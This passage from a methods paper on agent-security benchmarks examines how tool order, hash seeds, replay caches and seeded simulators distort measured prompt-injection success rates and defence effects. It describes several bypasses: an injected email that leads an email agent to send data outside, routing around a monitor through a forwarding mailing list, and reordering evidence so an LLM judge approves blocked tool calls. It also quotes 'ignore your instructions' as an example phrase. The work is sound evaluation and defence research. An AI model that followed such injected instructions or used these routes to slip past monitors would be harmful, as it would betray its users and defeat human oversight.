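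With Llama-3.1-8B, 118 attacks succeeded with the list reverse-sorted and 193 with it sorted, which raised the ASR by about 19 points, from 29.5% to 48.2%. Unlike a change of seed, sorting moved most of the verdicts that changed in the same direction. Eighty-four attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and nine only with the reversed one. The ASR rose by 6.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.6 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and changed by at most 2.5 points for the other four agents.

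The order of the list also affects comparisons between agents. Llama-3.1-8B appears 12.6 points more vulnerable than Mistral-Nemo-12B with the sorted list, but the two are 0.4 points apart with the reversed list, and both results are exactly repeatable.

The tool order to use depends on the claim. If an attacker can choose where its tool appears, the relevant figure for Llama-3.1-8B is the higher one, 48.2%. If a company's product always lists its tools in a known order, the test should use that order. If the claim is about an agent with a given set of tools in no particular order, an average over random orders is the fairest summary.

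None of these orders corrects a separate bias in ASB. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that the harness adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan even if the agent did not select it. When they let GPT-4o choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, its ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can add tools to the agent's toolkit, for example through a third-party platform, but such an attacker still has to get the agent to select the tool, and the benchmark skips that step. ASB's absolute success rates are therefore poor estimates of the risk to a deployed agent.

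### Failed runs scored as failed attacks

ASB has only two verdicts, so a run that crashes counts as a failed attack. Its client program sends two system messages at the start of a conversation, and the software that formats messages for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B rejects the second. In four runs that Bounite and Iklassov launched by mistake with the unmodified client, the server rejected all 400 requests. ASB reported an ASR of 0% each time, the best possible security score, although no attack had reached a model.

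Partial failures are harder to notice. One of ASB's defences, delimiters, puts markers around the user's task. With this defence, Mistral-Nemo-12B's formatting software rejected 71 of the 400 cases in one run, compared with four without it. ASB reported an ASR of 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs (two with the defence and two without), delimiters raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%.

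Excluding the rejected cases can bias the result, as with the server errors in Erdem's runs. Reporting the lowest and highest possible ASR shows how large the effect could be. In the run with 71 rejections, 120 of the 329 measured attacks succeeded. The ASR over all 400 cases would be 30.0% if every rejected attack had failed and 47.8% if every one had succeeded, so the run could not establish whether the defence helped.

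When an agent receives the request but makes no tool call, the harness has measured its behaviour and the attack has failed. But a defence can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by making the agent stop working, so Bounite and Iklassov recommend also reporting how often the agent calls any tool, and the ASR among the cases in which it does.

### The attribution margin

An experimenter deciding whether a defence changed the ASR needs to know how much irrelevant settings could have changed the ASR. Bounite and Iklassov call a setting content-free if the claim does not mention it and it carries no information about the agent, attack or defence. They require decision noninterference, which means that for every case $c$ and any two content-free settings $n$ and $n'$, the verdicts $y(c,n)$ and $y(c,n')$ have the same probability distribution. On a deterministic server the two verdicts must be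 equal, so one changed verdict shows a violation. Finding no changes does not prove the requirement holds for untested settings.

The influence of a change from $n$ to $n'$ is the share of measured cases whose verdict changes:

$$I(n,n') = \frac{\text{number of cases with } y(c,n)\neq y(c,n')}{\text{number of measured cases}}$$

When two runs have identical settings, this share is called the rerun floor. The floor is zero on a deterministic server, so any difference that appears there after a setting is changed must come from that change.

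The influences of a setting on the defended and undefended agents limit how far it can move the measured effect of a defence. Let $\Delta$ be the defended agent's ASR minus the undefended agent's. With $N$ cases, each changed verdict moves one of the two ASRs by $1/N$. If a share $I_D$ of the defended agent's verdicts changes, its ASR moves by at most $I_D$, and likewise for the undefended agent and $I_U$. The new effect $\Delta'$ therefore satisfies

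$$|\Delta' - \Delta| \le I_D + I_U$$

The two sides are equal only if every changed verdict moves the effect in the same direction. Bounite and Iklassov call the sum on the right the margin. An effect larger than the margin keeps its sign under any setting that changes no more verdicts than the measured settings did.

The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, shows how large the margin can be. With Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered the ASR by 4.5 points under one hash seed and by 1.8 points under another. Changing the seed altered 59 of the undefended agent's 400 verdicts and 44 of the defended agent's, so the margin is

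$$\frac{59+44}{400} = 25.8\ \text{points}$$

Both drops are far smaller, so these runs cannot rule out that some other order of the tools would reverse the result.

Bounite and Iklassov built a procedure on this bound, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), which attributes an effect to a defence only if the effect exceeds the margin under both seeds. They applied it to three defences on each of six agents, and five of the 18 effects passed. Instructional prevention, which wraps a warning around the user's task, lowered the ASR of three agents. Delimiters lowered the ASR of Qwen3.5-9B by about 8 points but raised that of Qwen3-8B by 18 to 20.5 points.

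Even an effect that passes this test may not mean that the agent handles attacks better. Instructional prevention lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's ASR by about 26 points, but the share of cases in which the agent called any tool also fell, from 94.6% to 40.8%. Of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped under one seed, 76 ended without a tool call. Among the cases in which the agent called a tool, the ASR still fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so inactivity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With delimiters on Qwen3.5-9B, the ASR among such cases did not fall. These comparisons are only suggestive, because a defence can change the cases in which the agent calls a tool.

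The margin is deliberately conservative because it counts every changed verdict against the effect. The sandwich defence lowered Qwen3-32B's ASR by 18.5 and 16.0 points under two seeds. Both reductions fell short of the 21.0-point margin, even though the ASR without a defence varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds.

A weaker requirement is that the effect keep its sign in any mixture of the two measured runs, where each case takes its verdict from either seed. A case whose verdict changed counts as half a success in the average of the two runs, so choosing the less favourable verdict moves the effect by only half a case. The average effect therefore has to exceed only half the margin. For Qwen3-32B, half the margin is 10.5 points, well below the average effect of about 17 points.

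The full margin, based on the two seeds, can also be too small to cover a change of sorting rule. Switching Llama-3.1-8B from a reversed to a sorted list changed 93 verdicts, while switching between the two seeds changed 59.

Many published effects are smaller than the changes the hash seed can cause. Zhang and colleagues reported 39 effects for the same three defences on 13 models, each based on a single value with no measure of variation. The median effect was 2.75 points, and 32 were no larger than 5.0 points, the range of Llama-3.1-8B's ASR across hash seeds. Bounite and Iklassov tested different models, so this comparison does not show that any particular result was wrong.

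### Keyed orders, averages and the matched test

Random tool orders are less of a problem if the experimenter controls the randomness and averages over it. In a keyed order, the harness shuffles the tools as follows.

1. The experimenter draws a random 256-bit number, the key.
2. For each test case, the harness combines the key with the case's identifier to make a separate key for that case.
3. It uses this second key to compute a hash of each tool's text and lists the tools in increasing order of the hashes.

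The same key always gives the same order, whatever the Python hash seed. Each case gets its own shuffle, and capital letters give a tool no advantage. To prevent accusations of choosing a favourable key, the experimenter can publish the key's hash before the runs and reveal the key afterwards. Bounite and Iklassov recommend this but did not do it for their own keys.

With a fixed key, changing the hash seed changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents. Changing the key still changed verdicts, because the tools have to be shown to the model in some order and the key determines that order. For Llama-3.1-8B, two keys gave different verdicts in 13.6% of cases on average, about as often as two hash seeds did without a fixed key. The average ASR over twelve keys was 38.1%, between the ASRs for the reversed and sorted lists.

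The share of disagreements between two keys indicates how many keys an average needs. As with repeated live runs, two runs of a case disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance of a single verdict. If $\bar I$ is the average disagreement across $N$ cases, the variance of an ASR averaged over $K$ keys is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \frac{\bar I}{2NK}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B's 400 cases, the standard deviation is 1.3 points with one key and 0.5 points with eight. This standard deviation covers only the variation due to tool order for these particular cases. The formula also requires verdicts to vary independently across cases. A single hash seed sets the order of every tool list, and the observed variance across hash seeds was 1.7 times what the formula predicts. With a separate key for each case, the observed variance was 0.9 times the prediction.

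The matched test uses the same keys with and without a defence, so both versions of the agent get the same tool order for each key. Subtracting the undefended ASR from the defended ASR gives one difference per key. If the defence had no effect and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, flipping the sign of any difference would give an equally likely result. The p-value is the share of all $2^K$ sign patterns that give a sum at least as far from zero as the observed sum.

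Bounite and Iklassov applied this test to the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, using eight new keys and a design fixed in advance. The ASR was lower with the defence under every key, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. Only two of the 256 sign patterns are this extreme (all negative and all positive), so the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, and 0.016 after correcting for testing two agents. On the other agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the defence had no detectable effect.

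The sandwich defence therefore fails the margin test but passes the matched test on the same agent. The matched test shows that the defence lowers Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on average over random orders, while the margin test requires the reduction to hold even under the worst order of comparable influence. The margin test suits settings that an interested party may have chosen. The matched test is more useful for a small effect when keys are drawn at random, though it took 16 runs here, while the usual comparison takes two, one defended and one undefended.

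### The order of evidence in LLM judges

The order of a model's input also matters when the model is a guardrail that approves or blocks another agent's tool calls. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven LLM judges 98 proposed calls, each with the relevant policy and conversation. Each judge could allow a call, block it or ask the user. Bounite and Iklassov then rearranged the parts of this evidence without changing the wording.

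Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most stable judge, but its decision depended on the order for 7% of the proposals. The figure was 17% for Qwen3.8-27B, 26% for K2-Horizon-375B, 65% for Gemma-3-27B and about 90% for the other three. Repeating the same order changed the decision for at most 4% of proposals. For the three most stable judges, every proposal with conflicting decisions was allowed in one order and blocked in another.

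An attacker who assembles the evidence could exploit this. For six of the seven judges, at least 71% of the proposals that the judge did not allow in the original order were allowed in at least one random order. The percentages for the two most stable of these six are based on only five and eight proposals.

To keep an attacker from choosing the order of the evidence, the guardrail presents it in three secret keyed orders and acts only if the judge gives the same answer each time. Otherwise, it blocks the action or refers it to a person. In simulations based on the recorded decisions, two independent evaluations of a proposal contradicted each other in at most 2% of cases, compared with 3% to 47% when each used a single order. The guardrail could not decide on 5% to 65% of proposals, depending on the judge. Bounite and Iklassov had no correct answers for the 98 proposals, so they could measure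 whether a judge was consistent but not whether it was right.

### Why hosted models hide the seed's effect

On a hosted model, a changed verdict may come from the seed or from the server. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated ASB runs with identical settings through Google's API, the verdict changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are as large as the seed's effect on most of the open-weight agents, and the experiment could not separate the seed's effect from the server's.

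Subtracting the floor can still miss a seed's effect. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 under one seed and 0.6 under another. Two runs with the first seed disagree half the time. Two runs with different seeds also disagree half the time, because $0.5\times0.4 + 0.5\times0.6 = 0.5$. Changing the seed raises the success rate by ten percentage points but adds no disagreement. Detecting this change requires comparing success rates over many runs with each seed.

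A setting that moves most verdicts in the same direction is easier to detect. If Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts vary independently, the variance formula with a disagreement of 13.8% gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the ASR of one run. A shift like the 18.8 points that sorting caused in Llama-3.1-8B would be much larger than that, even though many verdicts change on every rerun.

Irrelevant details can strongly affect results even when reruns vary little. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three hosted models on choosing the right tool calls, with no attacks involved. The typical standard deviation was 11 to 58 times larger across prompt changes that preserved the meaning than across reruns of the same prompt.

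### Seeds that choose the task

In some experiments, the seed is meant to change the model's input. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studied whether unwanted instructions and preferences persist in an agent over time. Each seed selected a different version of a task, with its own phrasing, distracting content and order of tool events. The models ran at temperature 0, and the seed had no effect on token sampling.

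In one test, Wang planted a preference in Llama-3.1-8B and checked ten turns later whether it still affected the answers. It did for all ten seeds, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 72% to 100%. The interval describes uncertainty about other versions of the task rather than how often the model would give the same answer to the same version, because Wang's seeds do not control variation on the provider's servers, such as the effects of batching. Wang repeated the test on several services to check for differences between providers and found the same patterns.

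In this design, the order of tool events is a declared part of the task, so a verdict that changes with the seed is evidence of how widely the result holds. In ASB, the hash seed changes the order of the tools without the experimenter's knowledge, yet the run still counts as the same case.

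## Recording model responses and replaying them

Replaying stored responses lets researchers repeat an experiment on a hosted model exactly, without new model calls. This works only while the agent makes the same requests as in the recording, and a new defence often changes those requests.

### What the harness stores and how it finds it again

During recording, the harness saves each request with the model's response, the model identifier, the settings, the time and any tool result. It also computes a lookup key from the full request. In *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), the key is a hash, a short fingerprint of the system message, user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and output format. During replay, the harness computes the key of each new request and returns the stored response if it matches a saved key.

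Replay can return the wrong response if the key leaves out part of the request. In the forum thread *Server replay with POST*, a user set the recording program mitmproxy to ignore request content, and every request to an address then got the first stored response. An email agent sends all its model requests to one address, so with this setting it would receive the model's first response again after reading the attacker's email.

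A key that covers everything may never match, for example if the prompt contains the current time. The harness can supply the recorded time, or convert requests to a standard form before comparing them. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which studies failures in groups of agents, uses a standard form and also checks the request's position in the run. But a conversion that sorted the tools by name would hide the changes in tool order that altered verdicts in Agent Security Bench.

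*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records an agent without changes to its code. It is a proxy that sits between the agent and the network, saves every exchange, and later replays the run with outside connections cut off. In 250 replays of five workloads, Mudasiru measured a fidelity of 1.0, which presumably means that every replay matched its recording. The median time per step fell by 98.3%.

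The project page for agrepl calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution". Replay returns saved responses without waiting for a model, which explains both its fidelity and its speed. Fidelity here measures how accurately the tool copies old responses, not how closely they resemble what the model would answer today. A network proxy also misses local inputs such as the computer's clock, which can change the next request.

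### Why the key needs a sample number

Repeated attempts at a test case begin with identical requests, so a cache that stores one response per request hash returns the first response every time. If an email has a 30% chance of success on each live attempt, ten live attempts produce three successes on average, but ten attempts through the cache produce either ten successes or none.

In the earlier example, ten attempts at each of 100 emails gave a standard error of 3.2 points. With the cache, it would be 4.6 points, the same as for one attempt per email, although the log would list 1,000 attempts. The repeats would also agree perfectly, so the model would look deterministic.

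Adding two numbers to the key prevents this:

$$\text{key} = (\text{hash of the request},\ \text{sample number},\ \text{occurrence number})$$

The sample number identifies the independent run, so run 7 gets the response recorded in run 7. The occurrence number distinguishes identical requests within a run, such as a retry after a malformed reply. Both numbers must stay out of the text sent to the model, because they would change its input.

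*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the occurrences of each model call, tool call and routing decision. If the agent runs a loop four times but the recording contains only three passes, the lookup fails and the replay stops. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that counting calls does not reveal when two calls swap places. It would not reveal a changed prompt either.

### Replaying responses, tool results or whole trajectories

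When a harness replays model responses, the tools, monitor and scorer still run. It can instead replay tool results to a live model, which keeps the inbox fixed while the model's choices vary. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) asks experimenters to state a rule for calls that are not in the recording. A harness can also replay a whole trajectory, taking all the requests, responses and tool results from the recording.

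Chawla and Koul compared two of these choices on six incidents in which a tool lacked a safety check. In one, an attack had changed which account would receive a payout. They tested the faulty tool and a repaired version against the recording of each incident. When the harness replayed every result, both versions failed because it returned the old unsafe result without running the repaired tool. When it replayed only the first model response, the faulty tool failed and the repaired one passed in all six incidents.

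Recording added about 23 microseconds per call, and 20 repetitions of the full replay were identical. These incidents used a deterministic stand-in for the model, so the experiment tests the replay mechanism but not its use with a hosted model.

Other papers use "replay" for different procedures. The "exact" mode in *NovaFabric* (2026) reports whether a recording meets the conditions for an exact rerun, but doesn't rerun anything. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) records successful behaviour so that an agent can reuse it on similar tasks. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) resends recorded inputs to a model to check that an agent used the model it declared.

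### A monitor denies the third call

Suppose the email agent ran without a monitor and completed five steps. The experimenter now adds a monitor that refuses messages to unapproved addresses, and replays the model's responses.

| Step | Recorded model response | Recorded result | Replay with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the newest email | An ordinary email | Same request, same response |
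| 2 | Read the next email | The attacker's email | Same request, same response |
| 3 | Send "confirmation" to the outside address | "Message sent" | Same response, but the monitor denies the call |
| 4 | Read the inbox again for a reply | No new email | The request now contains the denial, so no key matches |
| 5 | Write the summary | The run ends | The replay never gets here |

The replay shows that the monitor denies this call, but it cannot show what the agent would do next, because the model never saw a denial during the recording. The agent might stop and write the summary, or it might retry the same address. It might also send the word to an approved mailing list that forwards messages outside, and the attack would then succeed despite the monitor.

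The recording still puts limits on the ASR. Runs in which the monitor denies nothing replay to the end and keep their verdicts, provided the monitor changes nothing else that the agent sees. Suppose $D$ of $N$ recorded runs contain a denied call, and $S$ of the others are successful attacks. For these recorded openings,

$$\frac{S}{N} \le \text{ASR with the monitor} \le \frac{S+D}{N}$$

Suppose 30 of 100 recorded attacks succeeded, and on replay the monitor denies a call in 28 of those runs and in 4 runs where the attack failed. Then $S=2$ attacks succeed without a denial, and $D=32$ runs have an unknown outcome because the recording doesn't show how the agent would have responded to the denial. The attack success rate (ASR) with the monitor is therefore between 2% and 34%. Reporting 2% would assume that the agent never finds another way to complete the attack after a denial.

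### Changed prompts and forced responses

A changed prompt usually breaks the replay at the first step. If the experimenter adds a warning against following instructions in emails, every request includes the warning and therefore has a new key, and the recording contains no response for that key.

Ignoring the mismatch and returning the old responses would make the agent act exactly as it did without the warning. With the same tools and scorer, the ASR would also be the same, so the warning would appear to have no effect, however well it works on the real model. Replaying the old responses after a monitor's denial would make the agent in the table look for a reply to a message it never sent. The agent would also never retry, so the monitor could look better than it is.

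Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* recommends a new recording when an agent's instructions change significantly. But it suggests trying 100 versions of an agent against one recording of an expensive model. If those versions have different prompts, the recorded responses cannot show which prompt is better and can only test changes to the software that processes them.

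### Continuing the run live

The experimenter can replay the run up to the denial and then call the model, which Nakajima calls a fork. A fork that changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run needs new model calls only from that step onward. In the email example, the harness would replay steps 1 to 3, give the model the denial and record its new response. Of the 100 runs in the earlier calculation, only the 32 with a denied call would need to continue with live model calls.

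Each continuation is a new sample from the model, so it needs repeating like any other live run. The model may also depart from the recording for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The harness can measure this by continuing the same openings with the original "Message sent" result and comparing the two sets of continuations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing the cause of agent failures, similarly reports how often the agent's actions match the recording. If the provider has retired or updated the model, the continuation comes from a different model than the opening, and the comparison mixes the monitor's effect with the effect of changing models.

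Nakajima's framework has a permissive mode that makes a fresh call whenever a request has no match in the recording. This is convenient for development, but a security experiment should record which responses were replayed and which were new. In strict mode, the framework stops at the first event that differs from the recording.

### What a recording can test

Recordings are useful for testing a scorer. The experimenter can apply a corrected scorer to every stored trajectory and see which verdicts change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. The stored trajectories also allow new analyses, such as counting the server errors that an earlier harness recorded as refusals.

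Rescoring an attack requires the recorded trajectories, not just the published totals. One agent-security benchmark provides a free command on its *Reproducibility* page that redraws its figures from stored metrics. The command checks the plotting code, but it can't rescore attacks from averages.

Replay also reveals regressions in the harness. If a new version lists the tools in a different order or drops part of a tool result, a strict comparison fails at the first altered request. A passing test shows only that the harness behaves the same on the recorded inputs. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and their tests detected 51. Another 110 were undetectable with these recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision. None of the undetected changes allowed the recorded unsafe action.

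The same method can test a monitor's decisions on recorded proposals. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) recorded 360 runs of unrestricted database agents, 30 for each of three models in each of four scenarios. It then passed the recorded proposals through a monitor that gives each risky action a price and denies it when the remaining budget is too small. At the reported budgets up to 6,250 units, the monitor let no destructive action through. At 6,500 units, it let one through in 53.3% of runs. The proposals were the same at every budget, so random variation in the models cannot explain the difference.

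After a denial, however, these replays continue with proposals the agent made when nothing had blocked it. Chen therefore uses live runs to count how many further risky actions an agent proposes after its first denial. The count varied by model and task.

An adaptive attacker causes a similar problem before the run begins. Someone who knows that the monitor approves messages to a mailing list can write an email that asks the agent to use that list. A recording of attacks written before the monitor existed contains no proposal by the agent to use the list, so the monitor can deny every recorded attack and still be easy to bypass. A recording of one model also cannot show how a later version would respond to the same emails.

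### AgentBouncer's logs and its live runs

Joos and Pradel (2026) used both log replay and live runs to study *AgentBouncer*, a defence for software engineering agents. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file. Sixty rules allow common harmless requests. A language model, the arbiter, decides on the rest, and a cache stores its decisions for the remainder of the run. With GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and arbiter, the defence lowered the ASR from 99.41% to 10.59% on 340 attacks.

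Joos and Pradel plan to release all trajectories, system-call logs and arbiter decisions, which would let others replay the recorded runs without model calls. They also used the logs to measure how much work the rules and cache save. On tasks without an attack, the arbiter made an average of 7.8 decisions per task. When they replayed the logs without the rules and cache, the average rose to 28,164 and the estimated cost rose from about $0.004 to $13.

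The replay counts these decisions without making them. The original log contains no arbiter decision on a request that a rule had already allowed, so the replay cannot determine whether the arbiter would have allowed it too. The count is also accurate only if the agent would have carried on as before. The extra decisions would take about 25 hours per task, but the experiment stopped any tool after four minutes, so a live agent would have run into timeouts long before it made all those requests.

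To test the agent without the arbiter, Joos and Pradel ran it again and denied every request that the rules did not cover. The ASR fell to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks solved fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. The denials blocked every attempt to write changes to files, and the agent often stopped calling tools after repeated failures. In the few tasks it still solved, it submitted a correct patch without writing the changes to the repository. The original logs could have shown which requests the stricter policy would deny, but not that the agent would give up or submit patches this way.

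## Replacing the model with a seeded simulator

A replay stops when the agent makes a request that isn't in the recording, but a behavioural simulator can always continue because a short program generates the agent's actions from rules or probabilities that the experimenter wrote. The simulator needs no model calls, and the same seed always gives the same verdicts. The simulated experiments in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* take about four minutes to run. However, the agent's behaviour comes entirely from the experimenter's assumptions, and running the simulator more times cannot show whether those assumptions are correct.

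### Building the simulator

For the email case, one simulated run has four steps.

1. The harness chooses a case, which consists of a mailbox, the user's request, the attacker's email and the call that the attacker wants. The simulator cannot read the email, so the experimenter gives it a number, the attack strength $s$.
2. The simulator computes the probability $p$ that the agent obeys the attacker.
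3. It draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 from a seeded generator. If $u$ is below $p$, the agent proposes the attacker's call. Otherwise, it writes the summary.
4. The rest works as in a live run. The harness passes the proposed call to the defence's real code, carries it out in a simulated mailbox if the defence allows it, and scores the effect.

In pseudocode:

```
function run_case(seed, case, attempt, d, monitor):
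    p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a + b * case.strength - d)))
    u = uniform(seed, case.id, attempt, "obey")
    mailbox = copy(case.mailbox)
    if u < p:                                  # the agent obeys
        if monitor.allows(case.attacker_call, case.request):
            mailbox.execute(case.attacker_call)
    return mailbox.sent_to(case.attacker_address)
```

The second line is the logistic curve:

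$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs-d)}}$$

Here $a$ sets the agent's general tendency to obey, $b$ sets how much the attack's strength matters, and $d$ is the effect of a guardrail. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* uses this curve with an extra offset for each task. Its defaults are $a=-1.1$ and $b=1$, with $d=1.5$ for a warning in the prompt and $d=2.3$ when the defence also marks untrusted text for the model (spotlighting).

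For example, let $a=-1$, $b=1$ and $s=2$. Without a guardrail, the exponent is $-1$ and the agent obeys 73.1% of the time. A guardrail with $d=1.5$ lowers this to 37.8%. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts against the guardrail and no monitor intervenes, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-0.378)^{10}$, or 99.1%. All three percentages depend on the chosen parameter values, and the last also depends on the assumptions that attempts are independent and no monitor intervenes.

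| Result | Assumption behind it | Result under another assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% obedience without the guardrail | $a+bs=1$ | 26.9% if $a=-3$ |
| Stronger attacks work more often | $b$ is positive | No difference if $b=0$ |
| 37.8% obedience with the guardrail | $d=1.5$ | 73.1% if $d=0$ |
| 99.1% success in ten attempts | A new, independent draw for each attempt | 37.8% if one draw decides all ten |

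The formula also assumes that the guardrail works equally well against every attack. Subtracting 1.5 in the exponent divides the odds of obedience by about 4.5, however the attacker words the email. A real warning might stop an email that says "ignore your instructions" but do nothing against one that imitates a colleague.

The monitor's decisions are real results even though the agent is simulated. Suppose the monitor refuses the outside address but allows an approved mailing list that forwards messages to the attacker. If the agent uses the list in 10% of the cases where it obeys, the obedience rate with the guardrail is still 37.8%, but the ASR is 3.8%. Running the monitor's code shows that it allows the list, but the 10% is another assumption.

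To measure how much a defence disrupts ordinary work, the simulator also needs rules for ordinary behaviour. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assumes a 5% rate of legitimate actions that no fixed policy anticipated and a 50% chance that the agent retries after a denial. With the paper's strictest monitor, the simulated agent completed 98% of ordinary tasks. This figure would probably be lower if real users needed unanticipated actions more often.

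### Scripts, rules, tables and an agent that always obeys

The logistic curve is only one way to choose the agent's next call. The alternatives suit different tests.

| Stand-in | How it chooses the next call | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Plays the same list of calls every time | Whether the harness and scorer work | Cannot react to a denial |
| Rules | Follows instructions such as "after a denial, try another address" | How a defence works over several steps | Takes only the detours its author thought of |
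| Probability table or formula | Finds a chance of obedience and makes a random draw | How success rates combine over cases and attempts | The probabilities may be wrong |
| Always obeys | Proposes the attacker's call every time | Which attacks a monitor lets through | Cannot measure the benefit of a guardrail |

Agent Security Sandbox, a benchmark with 565 cases and eleven defences, includes a deterministic mock provider that replaces a hosted model. (It shares the abbreviation ASB with Agent Security Bench.) The Sandbox's *Reproducibility* page recommends using the mock to check an installation and run automated tests of the code before paying for runs on a real model.

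*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a scripted planner that takes no account of the security policy, so that enforcement is the only difference between runs. The paper reports that enforcement adds a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. With a scripted planner, such overhead depends on how the script responds to a refusal. In a smaller experiment, the open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B replaces the planner and nothing else changes.

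In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied attacks hidden in security logs that a language model reads for a human analyst. They also built a mock analyst without a language model, calibrated to earlier publications on prompt injection. It covers 48 combinations of four attack strategies, four defences and three tasks. A simulator with a separate probability for each combination can represent a guardrail that stops one strategy but not another. Calculating the probabilities from a formula takes fewer numbers and also covers unmeasured combinations, but this requires assuming that they follow the same curve as the measured ones.

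*Parallax* (2026) skips the model and feeds harmful tool calls directly into a security layer. In live tests, three models refused to propose harmful calls with or without the layer, so the ASR was 0% in every configuration and the tests could not show whether the layer worked. Injecting the calls amounts to setting $p=1$, which removes the need to estimate obedience and makes the method useful for testing guarantees about a monitor.

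### Keying each random draw to its case

An ordinary pseudo-random generator produces numbers in sequence, so the number a case receives depends on how many draws came before it. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* how this can spoil comparisons between simulated epidemics with and without a vaccine. The same problem can affect the email agent.

Suppose a generator's first three numbers are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.20. Whenever the agent obeys, the simulator draws an extra number to choose the wording of the outgoing message.

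- Without the guardrail, the agent obeys if the draw is below 0.731. Email 1 gets 0.50, so the agent obeys, and the simulator uses 0.90 to choose the wording. Email 2 gets 0.20, and the agent obeys again.
- With the guardrail, the threshold is 0.378. Email 1 gets 0.50, so the agent does not obey and the simulator skips the extra draw. Email 2 therefore gets 0.90, and again the agent does not obey.

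If email 2 had received 0.20 in both runs, the agent would have obeyed it both times, even though the guardrail appears to have stopped both attacks. Buffalo and colleagues stress that averages over many seeds are still correct for each version of the simulation. The error is in comparing individual cases between runs that share a seed.

One partial solution is to give each component its own random number generator. *S5-HES Agent* (2026), a smart-home simulator, has separate generators for device placement, traffic timing, behaviour and attacks. It seeds each one with a base seed plus a number for the component. An extra draw in one component then leaves the others unchanged, but it can still shift later draws in the same component.

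Adding numbers can also produce the same seed twice. When *S5-HES Agent* runs a parameter sweep, it creates new base seeds by adding 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the numbers added to the base seed for each component were also consecutive, the second component of one run would use the same random sequence as the first component of the next.

A hash avoids both problems. The simulator joins the seed, the case identifier, the attempt number and the purpose of the draw into one string, such as `42|email-017|1|obey`. It computes the string's SHA-256 hash, reads the first 64 bits as an integer and divides by $2^{64}$. The resulting number behaves like a random draw between 0 and 1, and email 17 gets the same draw regardless of what happened before. Python's built-in string hash would not work unless the experimenter fixed the hash seed.

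The choice of fields in the key is a modelling decision. Buffalo and colleagues note that a key without the date would give a simulated person the same infection draw every day, in effect a lifetime susceptibility. If the key left out the attempt number, all ten attempts at an email would share one draw, as repeats do in a replay cache without a sample number. The ten-attempt success rate would then be 37.8% instead of 99.1%.

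Pandey and Bhujang seed each decision of their mock analyst with a hash of the log's identifier, the attack strategy, the defence, the task and the field. Anyone can therefore repeat the decisions exactly without access to a hosted model. But because the hash includes the defence, the same log gets a different random draw under each defence. This makes comparisons between defences less precise, though it does not bias the average success rates.

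### Sharing draws between two defences

If the key leaves out the defence, each email gets the same draw $u$ with and without the guardrail, so there are three possible outcomes.

| Draw | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.378 | Obeys | Obeys | 37.8% |
| From 0.378 to 0.731 | Obeys | Does not obey | 35.4% |
| Above 0.731 | Does not obey | Does not obey | 26.9% |

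Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers. Let $Y_0$ be 1 if the agent obeys without the guardrail and 0 otherwise, and define $Y_1$ in the same way with the guardrail. The average difference over $M$ pairs has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_0)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)\Big)$$

With separate draws, the covariance is zero and the expression in brackets is 0.432. Shared draws make the two outcomes more alike, which raises the covariance to 0.102 and lowers the expression to 0.229. The experiment then needs about half as many episodes for the same precision.

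Sharing random draws reduces variance more when two defences are similar. For example, guardrails with $d=1.5$ and $d=1.6$ give obedience rates of 37.8% and 35.4%, and shared draws cut the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of about 20. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to simulations of health and disease and reports that it reduced the number of runs needed more than tenfold for some applications.

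Shared draws can also make a guardrail look more consistent than a real one. In this simulator, adding the guardrail never turns a failed attack into a successful one. Real guardrails can have this effect, as when delimiters raised the ASR of some agents in Agent Security Bench. The simulator can therefore estimate the average reduction in ASR under its assumptions, but it can't predict which real emails a guardrail would stop.

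### Monte Carlo error and assumption error

Two kinds of error affect the simulated obedience rate of 37.8%. Monte Carlo error comes from drawing a finite number of episodes. For $n$ independent episodes, the 95% margin is

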